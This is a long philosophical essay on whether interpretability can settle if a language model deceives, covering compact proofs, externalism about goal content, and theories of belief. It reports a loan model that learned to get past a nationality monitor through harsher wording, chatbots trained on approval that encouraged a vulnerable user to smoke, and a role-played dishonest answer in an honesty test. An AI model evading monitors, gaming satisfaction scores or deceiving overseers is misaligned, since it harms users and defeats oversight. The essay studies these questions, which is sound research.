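Readers of the essay objected that "Is it deceptive?" is a coarse question. AlphaZero is a very strong game-playing program, and anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its individual moves without running it. Similarly, researchers would learn something important, without predicting any of a model's sentences, if they found a computation that checks whether the model is in a training environment and saw that its result affects much of what the model does.

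Another objection is that the argument would also rule out predicting people, who are at least as complicated as language models. Yet we predict people all the time from their goals and habits. The essay's author accepts this about people, but answers that assumptions drawn from past data are not guaranteed to hold in a new environment. One reader responded that hardly any science outside fundamental physics offers such guarantees. Prediction in unfamiliar conditions works poorly in ecology and well in chemistry, and it is hard to know beforehand which field interpretability will resemble. The same reader objected that calling something "irreducible" treats a matter of degree as a yes-or-no question.

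The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, shows how both sides can be partly right. In general, there is no shortcut for predicting what a large pattern will eventually do. But a small shape called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps as long as nothing is in its way, so we can predict its path without simulation. An irreducible system can therefore have reducible parts, and the question is whether deception is one of them. Even full irreducibility would not rule out constructability, because an ideal reasoner could still derive the behaviour by working through every step, though this would take as long as running the model.

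Running the model is also a poor substitute when the model behaves well only during tests, which is the case that worries safety researchers most. Such a model would pass, and the test environment can never exactly match the real one.

### Turning an interpretation into a proof

Researchers have derived the behavior of some very small networks from their internal mechanisms. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 single-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They interpreted one of these models and found that the same account held for all of them. The model gives more attention to larger numbers, with each increase of one multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and it copies whatever it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output.

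They then used this account to prove theorems of the form

average score of the model over all inputs ≥ b

where the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and gives the exact accuracy. Shorter proofs use the interpretation to avoid most of this work. For example, attention produces a weighted average of what it copies, so a sequence with many different numbers can't do worse than the worst of certain simpler sequences. To show that the model gets 10, 20, 50, 30 right, it is enough to check sequences that end in 30, have 50 as their largest number and contain at most one of 10 and 20. Wherever the interpretation leaves something unexplained, the proof assumes that it takes the most damaging value possible.

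| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force, with no interpretation | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Checks only sequences with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Uses the full interpretation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for adding up uneven quantities | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

In the middle rows, a partial interpretation reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. But the shortest proofs guarantee far less than the true accuracy, because the interpretation is only approximately correct and the worst case has to be used for whatever it doesn't capture. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was closer to the true accuracy for models that the interpretation fitted more closely.

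Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle "compounding structureless noise". When they approximated each of several matrices separately, every error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. If each layer of a network could magnify an error by 10%, for example, the error could be 117 times as large after 50 layers. In practice the errors mostly cancel, but a proof can't rely on that without explaining why, and Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation. A dictionary's reconstruction error would cause the same problem in any proof about features.

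Deception adds two difficulties. The proofs need a formal rule for scoring each answer. Such a rule is easy to write for "the largest of four numbers", but nobody has one for deception, and people find even individual cases hard to label. The theorems also guarantee only average accuracy, while a claim that a model never deceives would need a proof with no exceptions. A guarantee of 95.3% allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs and doesn't show which inputs produce them.

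### How far the proofs have got

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper on explanation, treats this method as a general test of interpretations. A verifier program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. An explanation that merely sounds right will give a loose bound or need a long proof. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have extended the method to networks that perform modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) and related operations. They have had to write the proofs by hand, which is the main barrier to using the method on larger models. The paper proposes building the proofs from crosscoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that can learn features across several layers.

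*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) works with a larger network, at the scale of GPT-2, but changes the model and proves a narrower claim. It removes the normalisation steps, replaces some attention heads with short programs, and verifies a circuit of three connections that closes quotation marks. The result covers a fixed set of 1,280 prompts, and the paper states that it does not aim to verify whole language models.

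Other researchers try to prove something about the features themselves. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, first show why this is necessary. In their example, a request about growing a pathogen activates features for the biological sense of "culture", but after a small rewording the strongest features concern workplace culture. An inspector who relied on the features would block the first request and allow the second. Ladner and Althoff also compared the 20 strongest features before and after replacing one word with a synonym, in five model families. In the layer with the least overlap, roughly 8 to 16 of the 20 remained, depending on the model and the extraction method. When another model reworded the full text, as few as 2 remained.

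They then calculated how far an autoencoder's reconstruction could stray from the real activations under any combination of synonyms. For a set of activations H around a given sentence, they look for the smallest δ such that

every coordinate of h − SAE(h) lies between −δ and δ, for every h in H

where SAE(h) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of h. This turns the error term from something researchers measure on a sample into something they can bound for a whole neighbourhood of inputs. In the first layer of GPT-2, they proved a typical bound just under 1, which is about as large as the changes that synonyms cause in the model's own activations. Later layers were worse. Retraining an autoencoder with the bound in mind reduced it by about 90%.

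Even after retraining, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proven not to be displaced by synonyms. Some of this instability comes from the model itself, whose next-word prediction changed for 21% of the single-word replacements, and an accurate set of features should reflect such changes.

These bounds hold for one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff's method can't yet follow a set of inputs through a whole language model, so they estimate the set at each layer from observed activations. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does connect layers, but only up to four, in a synthetic transformer.

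### Could a person follow the derivation?

The main reason to hope for better is Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand whatever matters to a network's behaviour. The strong form lets people take as much time as they need and use notebooks, software and well-designed explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to the way one general-purpose computer can simulate any other, however slowly, if it has enough memory. They suggest that a mind that can understand explanations at all may, with enough help, be able to understand any explanation of a comparable kind, though they leave it to others to define "comparable".

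On this reading, the conjecture could be true and still be of little use to a safety team, because an explanation counts as understandable even if it would take a thousand people a century to read. The conjecture supports the claim that humans could in principle work out from the features whether a model deceives, but it adds little support for the claim that they could do so in practice.

Even if networks that generalise must contain compressible structure, it doesn't follow that people can fully understand them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves note that a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Someone looking for the most concise description of a network could also miss deception. Suppose a model lies only when a certain phrase appears. This rule is easy to state, but a description without it would be shorter, still readable, and almost as accurate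 on average.

The small transformers give mixed evidence. People found a simple algorithm that no one had programmed into the network, and it was accurate enough to shorten a proof enormously. But Gross and colleagues could not find a short argument for the part that copies the chosen number to the output, and had to multiply out its matrices in full. They think the parts they couldn't shorten are those they don't understand. Copying is half of what the network does, so even a one-layer model that picks the largest of four numbers has an important part that lacks a compact explanation.

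## Does the content of a goal depend on anything outside the network?

Even an ideal reasoner could not determine what a network's goal is about from its internal features and connections alone if the goal's content depends partly on how the network was trained or where it is running. Externalists think the contents of human thoughts depend in a similar way on the thinker's history or surroundings. Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, describes internalists as holding that a property like thinking that water quenches thirst supervenes on the thinker's intrinsic properties, which externalists deny. A bare majority of philosophers in a 2009 survey sided with the externalists, so neither view is a safe assumption.

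### Twin Earth and arthritis

The best-known argument for externalism is in Putnam's *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost identical to ours, except that the liquid in its lakes is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. People there call it "water", and it tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth may have the same feelings and inner monologue, but Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O and his counterpart's refers to XYZ.

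According to Putnam, people use "water" for whatever is the same liquid as the stuff they and their neighbours have been calling water. Whether something is the same liquid depends on the liquid, not on anything in the speaker's head. He also gives an everyday example. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and his concepts of the two were the same, but he still meant elms when he said "elm".

These examples concern what words refer to. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argues that what a person thinks can also depend on things outside them. A man has many true beliefs about his arthritis, but he also falsely believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints. Burge then imagines the same man with the same physical history, hearing and saying the same words up to that visit, in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider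 range of ailments. Burge argues that in this community the man has no beliefs about arthritis, even though nothing inside him is different, because nobody around him has a word with that meaning for him to learn.

For a similar case in AI, suppose two identical networks in different countries both aim to protect "personal data", a term that covers device identifiers in only one of the countries. If neither network has ever processed a text that settles what the term covers, Burge's reasoning implies that they aim to protect different things, even though they have the same weights, the most inclusive base. Both networks could exist in the same world, so even weak supervenience would fail for this kind of content.

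### What a state was trained to track

Other externalists think content depends on history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), teleological theories make content depend on functions, and most of their defenders think a thing's function is whatever evolution or a similar process selected it for. Ruth Millikan developed an influential version in 1984. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter by David Papineau, illustrates her approach with monkeys that climb trees when they hear one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls represent leopards, eagles and snakes because each response helps the hearers survive when that predator is present. If a shadow sets off the leopard call, the call still represents a leopard and is therefore false.

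Neural networks have no biological ancestors, but many of these theories also allow functions to come from learning. In Nicholas Shea's 2018 account, an outcome is one of a system's functions if the system reliably produces it in varied conditions and if having produced it in the past helps explain why the system behaves that way now. Learning from feedback can meet the second condition. Deliberate design can too, though the function then depends on the designer's intentions. Shea explains a system's success at its function by accurate representation and its failure by misrepresentation.

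Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever applied externalism to AI in their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*. Using the example of a program that scores credit applicants, they argue that a description of the program's inner workings won't show what its scores are about. They propose adapting externalist theories to machines by removing whatever applies only to humans. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen make a related argument that a language model's words may refer to things in the world because the history of its training text connects that text to those things. This argument is more plausible for words than for goals, since a model could inherit the reference of "welfare" from its training text without aiming at anyone's welfare.

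### Two networks with the same weights

Suppose two companies train chatbots from the same starting weights, on the same conversations in the same order, with the same random seed. After each answer, a score adjusts the weights:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η g(θₜ, xₜ, rₜ)

Here θₜ is the list of weights at step t, xₜ is the conversation, rₜ is the score, g is the rule for turning these into an adjustment, and η sets the adjustment's size. One company scores each answer by whether the user is better off a month later. Another scores it by asking the user straight away whether they liked it. By a very unlikely coincidence, every answer gets the same score at both companies. Because g uses the score but no information about where it came from, the network trained on welfare and the network trained on approval end up with identical weights.

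A selection-based theory gives a reason to say that the two chatbots have different goals. At the first company, the chatbot's habits survived training because they left users better off, and at the second because users liked them. If welfare and approval had ever diverged, the first company's scores would have followed welfare and the second's would have followed approval. The difference also affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose both chatbots later tell a user that a terrible investment is sound, and the user is delighted. The chatbot trained on welfare has failed at what it learned to do, while the one trained on approval has succeeded.

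The argument that their goals are the same is that the networks will always respond identically to the same inputs, even when welfare and approval conflict. If both would always choose approval, it seems odd to insist that one is aiming at welfare because of how somebody once calculated its scores. This seems even odder given that some storage systems keep only one copy of identical files. If both companies used such a system, a single file would have two histories, and a defender of the theory would have to say which history fixes the goal of a chatbot that runs from it.

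Selection-based theories also differ on which part of the history counts. The score was the immediate cause of each adjustment, so one could say that both networks learned to aim at high scores. If the second company intended its chatbot to serve users' welfare, the chatbot's design suggests one goal and its training another. The philosopher Cao describes an alternative on which a function depends on present rather than past selection pressure. On that view, if one company bought the other and scored both chatbots in the same way, their goals might come to match even before any weight changed.

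The objection from missing history is older than AI. Richmond's *What Really Lives in the Swamp* discusses Swampman, a physical duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Many people find it obvious that Swampman would have thoughts, although nothing has selected his brain states for anything. Shea's account is less drastic than theories that require evolution, because Swampman would soon acquire contents by learning from experience. A network whose weights came from a random number generator and never changed would have no learning history, even if its weights were identical to those of a trained chatbot.

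Twin Earth is also an imperfect model for this pair. Oscar cannot tell H₂O from XYZ, so his dispositions don't favour either one, and what he means has to depend on his surroundings. Welfare and approval often require different actions, in ways a capable chatbot can recognise. Its choices in those cases depend on its weights and are evidence about its goal. The case for history determining a goal's content is strongest where the network can't tell the candidates apart.

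### Causes that begin outside

Interpretability researchers face a version of the same question when they say what an internal variable represents. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. Méloux and colleagues tested for this kind of match in their XOR network. Geiger and colleagues suggest that an internal state gets its content from its causal role, which includes its upstream causes as well as its downstream effects.

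Their example is a system that sees two pairs of pictures and decides whether the pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched. One internal variable registers whether the two faces in the second pair have the same expression. It represents this because it meets three conditions:

- it carries information about whether the expressions match;
- the system uses that information to do the task;
- it can be wrong, for instance if someone sets it to "different" when both faces are smiling.

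Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have contents and set aside how they acquire them, which leaves room for externalism. If someone fed the same system pairs of traffic lights, coded with the same numbers, the variable that had been about faces would register whether the lights matched in colour, even though nothing inside the system had changed. The variable is about faces because of causes that begin outside the system.

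A causal-role test for content may also be too easy to satisfy. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof by Sutter and colleagues that, under mild conditions, a network that performs a task implements every algorithm for it if any reversible recoding of the network's activity is allowed. An internal state could then have almost any content that some algorithm assigns. Geiger and colleagues mention restricting the recoding or adopting an independent theory of content as possible remedies. A selection-based theory could be that independent theory, but allowing only simple recodings might solve the problem without appealing to history.

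### Three ways the outside can matter

Arguments about context often treat three kinds of dependence as one. A bank might use copies of one chatbot in two towns, and each copy might send a customer the message, "Our branch on Station Road is closed today."

The town determines which branch the statement is about. Externalists have this dependence in mind, and it applies to goals too. If different banks run the two copies, and each copy aims to help its own bank, the copies aim to help different companies.

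The town also determines whether the statement is false and whether anyone is misled. Suppose both copies are trying to keep customers away, but one of the branches is closed. One customer comes to believe something false and the other learns the truth. If deceiving someone requires success, only one copy has deceived anybody, and no description of the chatbot's internals could show which. Deception in this sense therefore does not supervene on them, but this matters little for judging the chatbot, since both copies were trying to mislead. Strategic deception depends on trying, so it is not affected.

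Finally, the surroundings can change what the chatbot does. If one bank adds its opening hours to the instructions, its copy may answer differently. But only the input has changed, and the claim that features fix a property is compatible with different behaviour on different inputs. Evidence that a model behaves badly in one setting and well in another therefore doesn't support externalism.

### When the training environment changes the result

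A training environment can make a large difference to behaviour. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on scores from another language model that predicted how satisfied each simulated user would be. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they preferred answers that pleased them at the time but harmed them later. In one example, a 23-year-old who wanted to work in modelling asked about taking up smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot encouraged it. When a stressed parent wrote more cautiously, the chatbot suggested healthier ways to relax.

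The researchers measured how much more harmful the answers to gameable users were than the answers to everyone else. They then compared the largest gap during training with the size of the model:

| Environment | Rank correlation between model size and harm gap |
|---|---|
| Life coaching, with the user's vulnerability stated outright | −0.84 |
| General advice, with vulnerability shown only by writing style | +0.81 |
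| Political questions, with entrenched views shown only by writing style | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer in the coaching environment and more harmful in the other two. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice environment step by step. Telling the chatbot it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation between model size and harmfulness, but the results came close to those for coaching only after the researchers also stated the users' vulnerability and removed the differences in writing style. Safety training mattered too, since two medium-sized models without it became about as harmful in the coaching environment as the smallest chat models.

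These results concern what a model does, not what its goals are about. The environment changed the models' weights through the text they read and the scores they received during training. Models from different environments therefore have different weights, and the experiment doesn't test whether two models with the same weights but different histories could have goals with different content.

These results raise a problem for inferring a model's goal from its training signal. The scores tracked predicted satisfaction in every environment, but models could earn high scores in different ways. In both advice-giving environments, for example, asking the user a question tended to raise the score. If a model's goal is whatever its scores tracked, then a model that encourages smoking and one that asks good questions both aim at user satisfaction, and that description leaves out the difference that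 matters to the user. Because the users were simulated, the results may not fully apply to real ones. A second language model also often disagreed with the scores, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds in much larger models.

### What identical networks share

Internalists can accept that history and surroundings affect what a thought refers to and still deny that this matters for psychology. According to *Content, Mental*, an encyclopedia entry, Jerry Fodor and Brian Loar both responded to externalism in 1987 by accepting that thoughts have wide content, which depends on the environment, and adding a narrow content that Oscar shares with his twin. One way to define narrow content is as a rule N that takes a context and gives a wide content:

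N(context) = wide content

For the goal "help the bank that runs me", N gives a different bank for each of the two copies of the chatbot. The copies have different wide goals but the same N.

Narrow content seems to be enough for prediction, because a network's history doesn't affect its output once the weights are fixed. To predict whether a chatbot will flatter an investor, a safety team needs to know how the chatbot weighs approval against welfare, which is the same in both members of the identical pair. To predict which bank will benefit, the team needs to know where the chatbot is running, but it can look that up separately.

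The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* notes that it is controversial whether narrow content exists and what kind of content it would be if it did. Narrow content is also hard to put into words, because ordinary words themselves have wide contents. Externalists can also reply that we talk about goals for purposes other than prediction. After an accident, investigators may ask whether a chatbot failed at what it had learned to do or did exactly what its training had rewarded. In the case of the two companies, the weights are the same, so investigators would need the training records to answer this.

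The difficulty with words affects features too. A label like "the Golden Gate Bridge" names a particular structure in California. If Twin Earth had its own bridge that looked the same and had the same name, an identical network there would have the same pattern of activity, but externalists would say the pattern stood for a different bridge. Williams and colleagues leave open whether such contents depend on inputs, outputs, training examples or relations to other internal patterns. If the base consists only of the patterns, then on an externalist view it doesn't fix wide content. If it also includes what the patterns stand for, it contains facts about the outside that nobody can learn from the activations alone.

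A defender can therefore claim at most that features fix wide content *together with* the network's history and surroundings. Even this claim requires a complete account of the features and their connections, and a decision about which parts of the history count. Narrow content, if it exists, is by definition independent of anything outside the network, so externalism gives no reason to doubt that the inside of the network fixes it.

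## Is there a definite fact about a model's beliefs and goals?

There may not always be a definite fact about what a system believes or wants, although the dispute over externalism assumes that a network has goals and asks what determines their content. Where there is no such fact, there may also be no definite fact about whether the system deceives, since deceiving someone involves having beliefs and aims. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) lists deception and intention among the ideas that depend on belief, and notes that no theory of belief is generally accepted.

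### Viruses and talents

In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. According to realism, asking whether someone has a particular belief is like asking whether she has caught a particular virus. The answer is an objective fact about her insides, which outsiders can often guess reliably. According to interpretivism, it is more like asking whether she has style or talent. We judge a pianist's talent by how she plays, not by looking for it at a particular spot in her brain, and two good judges may disagree about a borderline case without either having missed a fact.

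Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain what each view requires. On the representational account, which Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended, a system believes a claim only if one of its internal states represents that claim and plays the right part in the system's reasoning and action. On the interpretivist account, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. The system has these beliefs and desires if they best explain sufficiently complex behaviour, whatever happens inside it.

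*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an exposition of Dennett's view, points out that there is an objective fact about how well talk of beliefs and desires predicts a given system's behaviour for a given observer. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. An object's centre of gravity is a mathematical point, so nobody will find it by cutting the object open, but physicists can calculate its position and use it to predict when the object will tip over.

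If the representational account is right, features are the right kind of base for beliefs and goals, because a belief is partly a pattern that stands for something, and features are patterns of this kind. But the pattern must also play the right role in the system, so the base must include connections as well as features.

If interpretivism is right, a network's beliefs and goals depend on its dispositions, which are what it would do on every possible input. The full network fixes these, leaving aside whatever externalists would add. Features and their connections do so only if they account for all of the network's behaviour, and no particular feature has to be present. Smith and colleagues, who adopt a version of interpretivism, say that explicitly representing a belief may be sufficient for having it but isn't necessary. Suppose a chatbot keeps giving users reasons not to cancel their subscriptions.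 If the goal of keeping subscribers best predicts what it says, interpretivism implies that it has that goal, even if the goal is tacit and an inspector finds no feature for it.

### A log of a network's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers try to identify a network's beliefs and goals directly. He calls these propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude towards a proposition. Finding the active concepts is not enough, because a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if researchers found the whole proposition, they would still need to find out whether the model believes it, desires it or takes some other attitude to it.

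His long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. The idea goes back to a 1974 paper by the philosopher David Lewis, who imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and trying to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Donald Davidson posed a similar problem a year earlier but allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour.

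Chalmers replaces Karl's physical facts with computational ones. For a neural network, these include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and he adds relevant facts about its environment. This is a far larger base of facts than a feature dictionary provides. The interpreter also needs a theory of which computational facts give rise to which attitudes. Nobody has a complete theory, and Chalmers grants that there may never be one.

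Current tools can only partly identify a model's beliefs and goals. To train a probe for a proposition, researchers have to know when it is true, and sparse autoencoders are better at finding concepts than whole propositions. Chalmers points out that a "sycophancy" feature might be active whenever a model flatters someone, even if the model is not using the concept of sycophancy or trying to be sycophantic. Of the methods he describes, a 2024 one by Feng and colleagues comes closest to reading whole propositions. It uses separate probes to find names and countries in a network's activity and another to match them, giving results like "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers found it unclear how to extend probing to goals.

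Chalmers also divides attitudes into momentary ones, which he calls occurrent and places in a network's activations, and standing ones, which he calls dispositional and places in its weights. A system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so no log could list all of its dispositional attitudes.

Critics have objected that dispositional attitudes add nothing useful to a description of circuits. One network might store p and, when asked about "p or q", work out the answer with a general circuit for "or". Another might store "p or q" as a separate item. A thought log would record the same belief for both, but if a user later convinces them that p is false, the first may drop "p or q" while the second still asserts it. Researchers could restrict the log to attitudes that take little computation to activate, but the critics say it would then be simpler to describe the circuits.

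Chalmers accepts that a description of the algorithm often predicts a system's behavior better. But it may be too complicated for people to follow, it doesn't give the system's reasons, and it can miss what different systems have in common. For example, two models with different circuits might both play down a risk because they want the user to go ahead. He also suggests an extension called reason logging, which would record that one network holds "p or q" because it holds p. Reason logging answers the example, but it does so by putting some of the circuit's structure back into the log.

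### Stable representations and unstable conduct

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs and desires. They first argue that models represent the world according to the leading theories of representation. A model's internal states carry information about the world, affect what it does, support sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from training, which is a selective process. One of their main examples is a network that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. The network also played well in games that began with an opening move missing from its training data.

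Belief and desire require stable dispositions to act as well as representations. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for such dispositions suggestive but inconclusive. Coding agents break a task into steps, test their work and change the plan when it fails, and it is natural to explain this by their beliefs and desires. However, their goals come from the user's instructions, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last one. The most serious problem is that small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly alter a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal.

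There are two ways to attribute beliefs to a model that gives inconsistent answers, and they have very different implications for deception. Suppose a chatbot tells one user that a supplement works and another that it doesn't. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs, so neither agent has contradicted itself. Chalmers makes a related proposal in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, that we are talking to a "quasi-agent" tied to the memory of one conversation. Or perhaps a single agent has a stable goal, such as pleasing users, and says things it doesn't believe in order to achieve it, in which case the inconsistency is evidence of lying. If the model has no stable beliefs, it is neither lying nor sincere.

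Goldstein and Levinstein think that representationalists will find such questions easier to settle than interpretivists will, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that this access is enough. They distinguish believing something from accepting it. To accept something is to treat it as a sufficient basis for action, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent throughout a trial, though she would not bet her house on it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. A probe that finds a "true" direction in a model's activations could be detecting either. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and watch what the model does.

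The same problem affects intentions. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, it may settle on a final word while another possible rhyme still influences the line. One philosopher took this as a sign that the model isn't committed to its choice the way a person with an intention would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people who have settled on a plan often keep a fallback in mind and let it shape what they do.

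They compare the situation to biology, using an example from a 2017 critique of neuroscience in which someone who had studied only an ostrich feather would be unlikely to guess that flight exists. This is a good argument for studying behaviour first, because behaviour shows what the internal parts are for. But it doesn't show that two networks with the same features and connections could differ in what they believe. If belief and acceptance lead to different behaviour when the stakes change, something inside the network must produce the difference, and a fuller account of its circuits would include it.

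### Three ways to mislabel deception

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough such examples, and identify three sources of doubt.

A misleading act may be a reflex rather than a strategy, as when an opossum plays dead. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to hide what it was doing, or it might have acquired a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. Smith and colleagues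 guess that it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but say that finding out would take further work.

A model may also be playing a part. In one honesty test, the instructions tell the model that it is a secret agent guarding classified documents, that there has been an incident nobody else knows about, and that the President is asking whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was. The test would count this answer as dishonest, but Gemini wrote it like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such instructions, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The stock-trading case raises a similar doubt, since its instructions ask the model to act as a trading bot called Alpha. If the model takes the exchange to be fiction, it may not be trying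 to mislead anyone.

Finally, what looks like a lie may reflect a changed belief. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, expecting it to lie about its identity. Gemini was very hard to talk out of claiming to be Qwen, although strong evidence that it couldn't be Qwen sometimes worked. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, which counts against the idea that it was just following instructions. Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it believed its false answer.

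Researchers can't avoid these doubts by looking for known falsehoods instead of deception, because whether a falsehood is known also depends on what the model believes. If training makes a model give a wrong answer whenever a certain phrase appears, the model may know the answer is wrong, or it may have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right.

### When several descriptions fit

Anyone who knows two of the three things, an agent's beliefs, its desires and its actions, can often infer the third. We can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and so infer what it believes from what it does. Researchers are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires. In a plain conversation, the model's only actions are statements, so researchers can't check what it says against what it does.

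A simple model shows how beliefs and desires can trade off. Suppose a coding assistant warns the user about a possible bug whenever

p × v > c

where p is how likely the assistant thinks the bug is, v is how much it cares about sparing the user the damage, and c is the cost of interrupting. Let c be 0.3. If p is 0.9 and v is 0.3, the product is 0.27 and the assistant stays silent. If p is 0.25 and v is 1, the product is 0.25 and it also stays silent. In one case it is nearly sure of the bug and doesn't care much, and in the other it cares but has doubts. Only the nearly certain assistant looks as if it might be concealing something.

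More observations would distinguish these two descriptions. If c fell to 0.26, only the nearly sure assistant would give a warning. But no observation of this kind could distinguish a description from one in which v and c are both ten times larger, because the assistant would make the same choices. Chalmers notes that desire has no obvious absolute scale, so there may be no fact about how much the assistant cares in absolute terms. This indeterminacy is harmless because it doesn't affect what the assistant does.

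Beliefs can be indeterminate in a similar way. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at the office and realises that he has left his keycard at home. He might believe that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface. Several of these beliefs might fit everything he says and does, and there may be no deeper truth about which one he holds. Lajos Brons argues in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs* that different propositions can describe the same belief and that none captures it fully. Even philosophers who think that the content of beliefs is mostly definite allow for some indeterminacy. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, for example, rejects Dennett's suggestion that its author thinks this content is always highly determinate.

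Other cases do matter for honesty. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Saying that the model believes the tower is in Rome therefore predicts only some of its behaviour. Chalmers suggests treating unstable answers like these as what Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", where a person has no definite belief. If the edited model told a tourist that the tower was in Paris, it would be lying only if it believed otherwise, and there might be no fact about whether it did.

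Supervenience can still hold when there is no fact about whether a network is deceptive, if the features fix which of three statuses the network has: deceptive, not deceptive, or indeterminate. In an indeterminate case, the features can fix only that the matter is indeterminate. A larger dictionary of features or a perfect account of the circuits would not give a yes or no answer, and an ideal reasoner who knew everything about the network would also conclude that there isn't one.

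This also limits what counts as a matched pair. If experts disagree about whether to call two networks with the same features deceptive, their disagreement doesn't refute supervenience, because one network would need to have a different status from the other. If 20 of 100 test transcripts have no right label, a detector that agrees with the researchers on all 100 has partly learned how they settle unclear cases.

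### Is the fault in the features or in the question?

An interpretivist can answer this by asking whether the competing descriptions of a model's beliefs and goals predict different behaviour in any circumstances. If they do, there is a fact about which description is correct, and a set of features that doesn't reveal it is incomplete. Otherwise, there is no further fact to find. A representationalist would reject this test because two systems might behave identically while only one has an explicit representation of its overseer being fooled. On her view, examining the systems' internals could reveal this difference even though their behaviour doesn't.

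On either view, there is probably a definite fact about whether the loan model is planning to get past the monitor or acting from habit. Researchers could tell it that a new monitor also penalises harsh language and see what it does without further training. A planning model might look for another way to signal nationality, while one acting from habit would probably carry on as before. This matters to developers because ordinary retraining is likely to remove a habit, but a strategic model might try to defeat the retraining.

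The secret agent case is harder. Gemini readily drops such a part when someone tells it to stop, which suggests that it was treating the scene as fiction. But Smith and colleagues are unsure whether it "believed" the scene was fiction before anyone raised the question. Giving it real actions to take could help settle this, because a model that falsified actual security records would be doing more than telling a story. If the model only ever produces text within the scene, there may be no further fact that determines whether it is acting or lying.

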